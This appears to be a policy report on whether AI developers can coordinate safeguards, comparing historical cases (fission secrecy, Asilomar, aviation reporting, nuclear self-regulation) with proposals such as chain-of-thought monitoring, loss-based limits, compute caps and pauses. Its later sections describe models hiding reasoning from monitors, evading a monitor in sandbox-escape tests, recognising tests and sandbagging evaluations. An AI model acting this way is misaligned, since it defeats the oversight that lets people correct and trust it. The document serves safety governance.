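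A shared danger can also give rival states a reason to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. The outcome depends heavily on how large an advantage the winner would gain and how likely the winner is to survive. A government that expects to lose control of the technology has little reason to build it first.

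*Against racing to AGI* (2025) examines the view that a country, usually the United States, should try to reach AGI before anyone else. This view assumes, among other things, that another country is racing or soon will be. The paper argues that racing has severe problems even if one accepts much of the racers' outlook and cares only about national self-interest.

That assumption can also be self-fulfilling. If American executives keep saying that China will never slow down, Chinese executives will reasonably conclude that the Americans don't intend to either. Each side's estimate of *p* falls, and both race harder. The claim is also convenient for anyone who wanted to build the technology anyway, because it lets them present a profitable decision as a duty, and outsiders can rarely check it.

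Some critics therefore regard talk of a race as an excuse. Fortune reported that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. This suggests that the rivalry is real, but a company under pressure can still exaggerate it. Its behavior once the pressure eased would show whether it had. Anthropic's promise to delay if it has a clear lead is one of the few commitments that could test this. But the promise applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close, and a company that can't see inside its rivals may never have that evidence.

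## Have other fields agreed on safeguards before disaster struck?

Scientists have at least twice held back dangerous work before it hurt anyone. American physicists kept fission research out of print in 1940, and biologists put off certain genetic experiments in 1974. Aviation and nuclear power have longer-lasting arrangements for sharing warnings, but people set those up only after a fatal crash and a partial meltdown.

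### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1940

The physicist Leo Szilard worried about nuclear weapons years before anyone knew how to make one. In 1933 he began to wonder whether a particle that hit an atom's nucleus could release two more, which would hit other nuclei and start a chain reaction. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart, describes how Szilard patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and in 1935 proposed that physicists share dangerous results only within a few countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind. Szilard predicted that action would seem "premature" to many people until it was too late.

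In January 1939 Leo Szilard learned that other scientists had split uranium. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the danger was real and taking precautions.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris. He suggested that they might need to stop publishing, and said he would cable if he and his colleagues agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot about fission but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot's team published evidence that splitting uranium releases neutrons, which a chain reaction needs.

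The Columbia group had found the same thing, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay its papers. At the end of March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a detailed plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

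Joliot's team refused, replying that the proposal was reasonable but too late because an American news release had already described the Washington group's work. This was a misunderstanding, since that work concerned a different and harmless kind of neutron emission. The French also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If others published first, Joliot's team could lose the credit and the money to develop nuclear power. Their position looks much like that of a company in an assurance game that underestimates the chance that its rivals will wait. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have made the plan more believable.

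In April the French group published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. Scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments, which began official research. The Columbia group stopped withholding its results and published too.

A similar plan succeeded the next year. In June 1940 two scientists at Berkeley published the first step toward making plutonium, and physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, newly elected to the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote to journal editors asking them to send fission papers to his committee. The committee would show sensitive papers to a few researchers and publish them later with their original dates. Within weeks it controlled what American physicists published on fission, without government involvement. By then France was falling to Germany, so few people needed convincing of the danger. Breit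 also needed only American laboratories to agree, and he could reach them through a handful of editors.

### Did the secrecy slow Germany down?

The best evidence that withholding research made a difference concerns carbon. In 1940 Columbia held back Fermi's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it a cheap material for slowing them down in a reactor. German physicists wrongly concluded from their own measurements that carbon absorbs too many. They turned to heavy water instead and never got enough of it. The historian Spencer Weart thinks publishing Fermi's result might have changed the course of the war.

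Other historians are less sure. Mark Walker has argued that German army officials learned that impurities had spoiled the carbon measurement, but thought purifying carbon would cost too much. The Germans also worked out some things themselves. Szilard had persuaded the Princeton physicist Louis Turner to withhold a paper on what turned out to be the plutonium route to a bomb, but Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker proposed a similar route in Germany that July.

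MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a study by Katja Grace of whether Szilard's efforts to keep fission research secret held lessons for advanced AI. She concluded that his efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much because the project was far behind for other reasons. Secrecy can also alert rivals. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing fission papers, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge him to build a bomb.

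### Recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1976

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different sources. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in hamsters. When Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, heard about the plan, he phoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment.

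By 1973 the technique was getting much easier, so private phone calls would no longer be enough. At a conference in New Hampshire that June, Herbert Boyer described how he and Stanley Cohen had joined pieces of DNA and copied them in bacteria. Some scientists there worried that bacteria with the wrong genes could spread disease. The participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences and, by a much narrower margin, to publish the letter.

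The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a request that scientists everywhere put off two kinds of experiment until they understood the risks better. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would add DNA from animal viruses. Boyer and Cohen both signed, so the researchers furthest ahead in the technique were asking for restraint that would delay their own work too. Berg later wrote that scientists observed the moratorium everywhere, though nobody was inspecting their laboratories.

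About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the moratorium. Nearly all were scientists, with a few lawyers and some journalists. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter calling for the moratorium, now wanted to lift it without new rules, and Joshua Lederberg feared that any guidelines would harden into law. Sydney Brenner's proposal to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory seems to have helped the others agree, because it let more experiments go ahead safely. The lawyers' warning that scientists could be liable for an accident seems to have helped too. On the last day, all but a few participants backed a statement that matched the strictness of precautions to each experiment's estimated danger and ruled out the most dangerous experiments for the time being.

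In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned this approach into guidelines with four levels of physical containment. Scientists who ignored them could lose their NIH funding, but companies using their own money did not have to follow them.

NIH began relaxing the guidelines within a few years, after experiments found little sign of the feared dangers. Perhaps the precautions worked, but most biologists concluded that they had overestimated the hazard. The case is therefore good evidence that researchers can pause together, but weak evidence that pausing prevented a disaster. It also shows that people can loosen an early safeguard once they know more, which partly addresses the fear that early rules last forever.

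Critics such as the historian Susan Wright have argued that the scientists agreed so easily because they had narrowed the agenda. The organisers left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people, and concentrated on laboratory accidents, which scientists could solve with technical fixes. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they were making public policy in private. In the organisers' defence, they had less than four days and might not have reached any agreement if they had tried to cover every issue. But laboratory technicians and people who lived near the laboratories had no vote on risks they would share. Leaving out biological weapons looks especially bad in hindsight, because the Soviet Union was then starting a secret programme that would use genetic engineering to make them.

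### TWA Flight 514 and the near miss before it

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud and strong wind. The controller told the crew they were "cleared" for the approach. The captain noticed his chart gave a minimum altitude of 3,400 feet for part of the area, but decided the clearance allowed him to descend to 1,800 feet immediately. The plane hit a mountain about 25 nautical miles from the airport, and all 92 people aboard died.

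Six weeks before TWA Flight 514 crashed on its approach to Dulles, a United Airlines crew made the same mistake on the same approach but landed safely. They later realised their error and reported it through United's new anonymous programme. According to NTSB's official investigation, *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), United warned its own pilots that such an approach clearance "generally put the flightcrew on their own" and spoke to Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) staff at the Dulles tower. It made no formal recommendations to the FAA, and no system existed for warning other airlines. FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328* concludes that wider sharing might have prevented the crash.

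But TWA did know that pilots could misread the phrase. The NTSB found that TWA and the US Air Force had both told the FAA about the problem, and it criticised the FAA for failing to act over several years. United's report would have added a frightening example from a particular airport, which is much harder to ignore than a general complaint about wording.

### How aviation's confidential reporting system works

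In May 1975 the FAA set up its own programme for reporting hazards. *Safety through confidentiality*, published by AOPA, an association of private pilots, says the programme received no reports in six months. Pilots didn't want to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, and their union insisted that somebody else receive the reports. The FAA turned to NASA, which had expertise in human error and no power to punish anyone. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

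A report goes through these steps, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else involved in aviation describes an unsafe event or condition, online or by post.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes a serious hazard, they send an alert without any names to the FAA or whoever else could fix the problem.
3. An analyst may phone the reporter for more details.
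4. NASA returns the part of the form that carries the reporter's name and keeps no copy. It removes other identifying details and adds selected reports to a public database.

The returned slip proves that the person filed a report, which can protect them if the FAA learns of a violation some other way. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that the agency may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot filed within ten days and had no other violation in the previous five years. The violation must also have been inadvertent and have involved no crime, accident or sign of incompetence. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.

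People trust the system. NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023, and the total had passed two million by the end of that year. The FAA says NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. According to AOPA, about 42% of reports have nothing to do with rule-breaking, so many people file without needing protection from a penalty. After pilots complained of blinding light from a solar power plant in the California desert, NASA issued an alert that helped get the plant's operators to move its mirrors.

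It is harder to show how many accidents the system has prevented. By the end of 2023 NASA had sent 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports, but it can't make anyone act on them. NASA's *ASRS* warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample, so a rise in reports about one hazard may only mean that more people are reporting it. Crashes in which a crew flies a working plane into the ground have become much rarer since 1974, but that is probably due in large part to the FAA making airlines install devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground.

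A midair collision over Washington in January 2025 killed 67 people and showed what can happen when an agency collects warnings without putting them together. Flying magazine reports that more than 15,000 near misses between helicopters and commercial planes were recorded at the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, 85 of them extremely close. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) faults the FAA for not analysing this evidence properly or acting on local controllers' concerns. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB* quotes an investigator as saying that the FAA mostly reviewed events one at a time and that "the pattern was missed". NASA and Morton Thiokol had made much the same mistake before the Challenger launch. Air traffic controllers also feared retaliation for filing reports, although aviation had set up a system to remove that fear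 half a century earlier.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake after a similar valve stuck open in 1977, but their reactor was running at low power and they caught it in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, urged the company to warn its other customers, but it had not done so by the time of the Three Mile Island accident.

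President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident recommended that the industry police itself better, and before the end of 1979 nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspectors include experienced staff on loan from other companies' plants, who know where problems tend to go unnoticed. Slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, describe the inspections as intrusive and based on plant performance. INPO keeps its reports confidential. If a company ignores a problem, INPO can take the matter to the company's board, and pressure from INPO can lead to a plant shutdown.

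INPO also uses embarrassment. It grades each plant, and Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes an annual closed session where chief executives see the plants ranked from best to worst. Poor grades can also raise a company's insurance costs.

The companies accepted this partly because they expected another accident anywhere to turn the public against all of them. The title of the main study of INPO, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared risk. The blogger Jack Devanney adds a financial reason. The federal Price-Anderson Act in effect made the companies insure one another, so a badly run plant could cost them all money. They also had little to lose by helping each other, since most electricity companies in 1979 had local monopolies and didn't compete for customers.

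Even so, some members challenged INPO in its first five years, until a review by senior executives gave it more authority. It could also be slow to get results. INPO had pressed Philadelphia Electric for years about poor management at its Peach Bottom plant when the federal regulator shut the plant down in 1987 after finding operators asleep on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives left. In 2002, after INPO had been inspecting the Davis-Besse plant for more than twenty years, workers there discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor.

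American plants have become much more reliable since 1979, and Rees considers INPO's self-regulation a surprising success. The federal regulator also tightened its rules after the accident, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from INPO.

### How AI compares

The table compares frontier AI with the four cases.

| Case | Who had to agree | Commercial rivalry | Cost of waiting or taking part | Ease of checking | Legal backing |
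|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | Laboratories in four countries in 1939, but only American ones in 1940 | Little, but strong competition for credit | Lost credit and funding | Editors could check papers but not private work | None |
| Recombinant DNA | Every laboratory able to use the method | Little at first | Months of delayed experiments | Hard, though scientists wanted to publish | Funding rules from 1976 |
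| Aviation reporting | The FAA and NASA, then individual staff | Strong, but rarely over safety | Low, since flights continued | Analysts could call reporters back | Protection from penalties |
| Nuclear power | A few dozen companies | Little | Repairs and some shutdowns | Fairly easy, since inspectors could visit every plant | A regulator that could close plants |
| Frontier AI | Perhaps a dozen companies, mostly American and Chinese | Very strong | Possibly the whole market | Hard for internal models | Mainly disclosure and reporting rules |

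AI most resembles nuclear power in the number of companies and their shared reputation. After the 2010 Gulf oil spill, a US commission recommended that offshore drilling create a body like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It argued that the industry's viability might depend on "its lowest-performing members", as quoted in Oil & Gas Journal. That argument could also apply to AI developers. Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths, so an industry may change its approach without a mass-casualty disaster, and the Hugging Face break-in has already led OpenAI to let in more outside assessors. But OpenAI chose its assessors and set their terms, whereas INPO inspected every nuclear operator.

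Commercial rivalry is the biggest difference. Electricity companies lost no customers by teaching each other how to run reactors, whereas an AI developer could lose many by showing a rival how it trains a model. Oil & Gas Journal conceded that oil companies had a legitimate worry about exposing proprietary information in this way. James Ellis, who used to run INPO, asked in the full title of a Stanford talk why its model can't be replicated (CISAC's *Self-Regulatory Lessons From the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*). Berg drew a similar lesson from Asilomar. In 2008 he wrote in *Nature* that scientists at public institutions should work out rules with the public as early as possible, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated a field, as they now do in frontier AI.

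The fission case may be closer to AI in other ways. AI Impacts, which looks for past efforts that resemble early work on AI risk, notes that the nuclear threat was fairly novel and that people probably expected it to arrive fairly abruptly. The Paris refusal also shows AI developers that one capable group outside an agreement can undo it. But the physicists were trying to keep knowledge from an enemy. AI developers need to warn their rivals, including those in China, and secrecy like that of 1940 would make this harder.

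Aviation's reporting system looks the easiest to copy, because nobody has to stop work to take part. Sean McGregor and colleagues partly modelled the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms from AI, on aviation's databases. But the AI Incident Database relies mostly on press reports, so it would probably have missed the United near miss, which only people in a few offices knew about. A neutral body could collect such cases directly from AI engineers. The FAA's 1975 programme failed to attract reports, which suggests that this body should not be a regulator.

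Anonymity would be harder to provide in AI. NASA can hide a pilot among thousands of flights by changing the airport's name to "ZZZ". If only two companies run a certain kind of test, removing their names from a report hides very little, and an employer could soon work out which of its engineers wrote it. An AI version would therefore have to rely more on legal protection for the engineer than on anonymity. It could also hold back details until several companies had reported the same problem, but that would delay the warning.

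## Can AI developers agree on common safeguards in advance?

AI developers have come close to a proposed agreement on one safeguard, chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an overseer reads the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In July 2025, researchers from rival companies jointly warned that they might lose this safeguard. By the end of 2026 it had become less reliable, and OpenAI's chief scientist was asking all developers to agree not to pass a common level of capability until they met a stated safety condition.

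### The joint warning of July 2025

Korbak, Balesni and 39 colleagues signed the warning, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, the UK AISI, METR, Apollo Research and several universities. Some were influential at their companies, such as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

Ordinary training decisions could accidentally ruin chain-of-thought monitoring, so Korbak and colleagues asked researchers to study what makes a chain of thought easy to monitor. They also asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results for each model, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if later training had reduced monitorability.

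These requests were easy to endorse because the paper set no minimum score and companies promised nothing by letting their staff sign it. But the paper gave its warning while readable reasoning still worked as a safeguard, and it made the danger common knowledge. A developer that later gave up readable reasoning couldn't claim that nobody had seen the problem coming, and its rivals would know that.

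### How the safeguard weakened

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, September 2026) describes chain-of-thought monitoring as OpenAI's main bet for checking whether its alignment methods work. If training grades only a model's results, the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its reasoning. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to avoid pressure to make it presentable.

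Pachocki then reported that OpenAI could rely on this method less and less, and gave three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning separate from the text they supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Finally, better pretraining makes them much smarter even when they write out no reasoning.

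The third reason, and the hardest to fix, is that models can do some reasoning without writing it down. This leaves no working to check, as when someone multiplies 17 by 24 in her head and gives only the answer. An OpenAI study from November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models' ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

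The UK AISI, working from outside the companies, found a similar trend. In December it reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. Because those models were following instructions, the tests measured what they can do, not how often they would try it. The UK AISI also concluded that developers do not yet have another method that can fully replace visible reasoning.

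Before OpenAI dismissed him, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments they could make to each other about monitorability. Almost nothing else about that work is public, and no group of developers had announced such a commitment by early December.

### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

On 22 November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the next piece of text. Models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For a test text of *N* tokens, the loss is

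*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the correct token *i* after reading the tokens before it, and Σ adds up the *N* terms. Suppose a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Its errors are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which add up to 2.30 and average 0.77. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, so the "log-perplexity" in Pachocki's essay is the loss itself.

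He thinks this number matters so much because training a model mostly means building a good predictor, and later methods use the resulting intelligence. OpenAI had never published its scores before. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main scores.

| Model or stage | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
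| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| The window ahead | about 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% to 51% |

The last two columns assume that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual. The typical probability is the geometric mean, *e*^(−*L*), and it rose by only ten percentage points between a fluent chatbot and a model that could solve open mathematical problems. The step from 0.76 into the window is about as large as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" in that window, but he doesn't know what they will be and warns that developers may not be testing for them yet.

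Progress towards the window has been uneven. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss despite coming almost three years apart. The loss fell steeply from GPT-5.3 onward, and OpenAI has an internal model that scores better than any it has released. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its test text was small.

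Pachocki proposed that the industry specify a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, and state what developers must achieve before anyone exceeds it, such as developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Further limits would follow. Loss is a useful measure for this purpose because, if better pretraining lets models do more thinking out of sight, a monitor is likely to miss more as loss falls.

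Sam Altman endorsed the idea the same day. But Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

The safety condition may be harder to settle than the number. Suppose developers agreed that a new monitor must miss fewer than 1% of attempts at sabotage. To show this with 95% confidence, they would need the monitor to catch every one of about 300 staged attempts, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. That is feasible, but the result would apply only to the kinds of sabotage they staged, and only if models behave the same way in tests as outside them. Pachocki expects models in the window to be better at recognising tests. If developers set the condition too loosely, the limit won't restrict anyone, and if nobody can meet it, the limit becomes a permanent ban that companies will be tempted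 to abandon.

There is also a case against stopping at all. In his September essay, Pachocki wrote that the best argument he saw for training much smarter models quickly was the need to defend against dangerous AI, for instance by securing important computer systems. A limit that only careful companies respected would weaken those defences. He still thought that need should not become "an excuse for recklessness".

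### Why companies can't compare their scores directly

Each company divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two equally good models read the same text, and each model's errors add up to 1,000. The first company splits the text into 1,000 tokens, so its model has a loss of 1.0 per token. The second company splits it into 1,250 smaller tokens, so its model has a loss of 0.8 per token. That difference of 0.2 is larger than the difference in loss between GPT-4 and the model that began producing new mathematics.

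In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026), David Manheim objected that such limits would favour OpenAI. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, so an unadjusted comparison would make its models look much closer to any limit. Three OpenAI employees quickly replied that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting the scores wasn't hard. Manheim accepted that the wording allowed an adjustment, but thought that a company seeking a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs fixing.

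The arithmetic is easy to fix by measuring error per character. If the text has 5,000 characters, both models have an error of 0.2 per character. Choosing the text is harder, because a model trained mainly on computer code will predict code well and novels badly, so two companies could disagree about which test is fair. If a neutral body kept one secret collection of texts and ran every model on it, the companies would have to trust only that body. Mowshowitz thinks the scores are useful even before anyone does this, because outsiders can compare each company's new models with its earlier ones.

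Publishing also had a drawback for OpenAI, as Pachocki acknowledged, because it gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. In Armstrong's model of a race, such knowledge can make teams take more risks if they are close together. OpenAI apparently thought the chance of a common rule outweighed this drawback. Ajeya Cotra of METR was very glad that OpenAI had published and hoped others would follow. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own scores or explain why the measure was poor.

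### Jared Kaplan's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve on 4 December and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

Pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model later learns from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a broad index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

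GPT-4o and o1 are 15.5 points apart. Since reasoning models appeared, the best models have gained about 14 points a year on a similar index published by the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, the gap is about 13 months of progress, and a limit on loss would not have reflected any of it.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a cap on loss would miss, using reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, capability still rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of such models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, capping loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would, especially once a cap had pushed companies to put all their effort into other kinds of training.

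Lawmakers have faced a version of this problem. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that rules for frontier AI largely assumed progress came from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to models that reason for longer before answering.

The second drawback Kaplan raises is that a company could game the measure. According to Phoenix, he thinks a developer could change its training, at almost no cost, so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as capable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limit is 0.70 and the test text is half code and half novels. A model with a loss of 0.6 on code and 0.8 on novels is at the limit. If its developer leaves most novels out of the training data and the loss on novels rises to 0.9, the average rises to 0.75, and the company can continue with a model that is just as good at writing code.

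His third objection is that companies that can't improve pretraining will do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Pachocki's September essay contains a possible answer. Reinforcement learning improves models partly through longer written reasoning, which overseers can read, whereas gains from pretraining let a model solve problems without writing out its reasoning. A limit on pretraining loss might therefore shift progress toward reasoning that people can see. How well this would work depends on whether the reasoning stays readable under heavy reinforcement learning, and Pachocki himself reports that models are learning to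 manipulate it.

Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These additions cover what loss misses but have their own weaknesses. A finished model may recognise a capability test and do badly on purpose, which seems less likely for a raw predictor not yet trained to pursue goals. Companies also disagree about how to measure the speed-up in research. Several measures together would be harder to game than any one alone, but developers would need to agree on what happens when one measure passes its limit and the others don't.

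### What Manheim and Stein-Perlman would prefer

Manheim agrees with Kaplan that limiting pretraining alone is not enough. He thinks developers should first stop all training until they have agreed on rules, because the risk is high and nobody knows how close the danger is. This would remove the temptation to drag out negotiations while building quickly. But it would also require every company to make the largest possible sacrifice before it knew what the others would accept, and in the two-company game described earlier, few would take that chance without strong assurance.

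Zach Stein-Perlman, who has long tracked AI companies' safety practices, rejected the idea of limiting models by capability at all. Commenting on Manheim's post, he argued, as Kaplan later did, that companies could easily raise perplexity without hurting the abilities they care about. Manheim replied that perplexity is harder to game than most other plausible measures, unless a company deliberately worsens its score on a known set of texts.

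Stein-Perlman's more important objection is that researchers can keep inventing better training methods while they wait at a limit, so capability may jump once the limit lifts or a rival steals the methods. If a year at the limit produces a year's worth of unused improvements, the pause has delayed the danger but made it arrive more suddenly. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised the same concern. Stein-Perlman also doubts that anyone will soon know how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. He would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for research or, as his second choice, to make them wait before using new models.

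### Compute caps

Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), published five days before Pachocki's essay, gives a detailed design for such a cap. Companies would keep all their chips but face a limit on how many they use to make AI more capable. In the paper's examples, a company without a cap uses 66% of its computing power to improve capabilities, while a company under a cap uses 20% for that and 51% to serve customers.

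Their scheme has four steps.

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the hours it used, who started it and what code or data it involved.
2. AI systems and people sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities work.
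4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

The random sample would make large-scale relabelling risky. If a tenth of the computing power that a company reports as harmless actually goes to capabilities, the chance that at least one of the 30 sampled projects is mislabelled is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If the share is a twentieth, the chance is 79%. But someone still has to recognise the mislabelled project from its description. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, particularly the use of computers that the company's logs don't cover. They think an auditor could limit the error to about 6% with further measures.

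Whether developers can agree depends largely on what they count as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that the simplest definition would include everything an AI company does. They propose a narrower one so that companies can still spend computing power on safety, but they would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up progress. The line is hard to draw. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, is a safety technique, but it began as a by-product of reasoning models, which were a major advance in capability.

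A cap on research computing addresses Stein-Perlman's objection better than a limit on models does, because researchers need computing power to find and test new methods. But a cap set as a share of a company's computing power would loosen as the company grew. With 3.3 times as many chips, a company held to 20% would do as much capabilities work as it did at 66%. And according to a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz, much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently, which a count of chip hours doesn't measure.

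### Waiting periods

Anthropic chose a simpler measure for itself. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI. He wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI helps to build a better successor. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) notes that Amodei acknowledged he had previously called for 60 days. Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) calls the 14-day period experimental and reports that Anthropic proposes a legal restriction of 60 to 90 days for everyone.

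A two-week wait would have the most effect in the situation that Amodei fears most, where AI greatly speeds up the building of new models. It would add at most 12% to the time needed for a new generation if that took four months, but would double the time if AI cut it to two weeks. However fast AI became at research, a chain of models that each helped to build the next could not exceed about 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, or six with a 60-day wait.

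A short wait also puts a company that goes first at little disadvantage. In the two-company game, if a company loses so little by waiting alone that it still does better than it would in a race, it should wait whatever its rival does. But a short wait leaves little time to learn anything. Six weeks were not enough for OpenAI's staff to grasp what their agents' message board meant, so 14 days may be too few to make sense of odd behaviour in a new model.

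Amodei also announced a delay in training one model. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Anthropic postponed the training by at least six weeks to strengthen security and improve alignment, and that no specific incident prompted the delay. Pretraining will start in January instead of November. Amodei still considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first.

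### Coordinated pausing

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which warning signs, rather than a schedule, trigger a pause. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and notifies the others, who pause related work too. They study the danger, put safeguards in place, and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

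Alaga and Schuett describe four ways for developers to coordinate a pause when one of them fails a safety evaluation. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement, hire the same auditor and promise to pause when any of its clients fails, or follow a law that requires them to pause. Under the first two, a company has to report its own failure, which would halt work at every developer, including itself. A shared auditor addresses this weakness and also protects the leading companies from a laggard that might exaggerate a failure to make them stop while it catches up.

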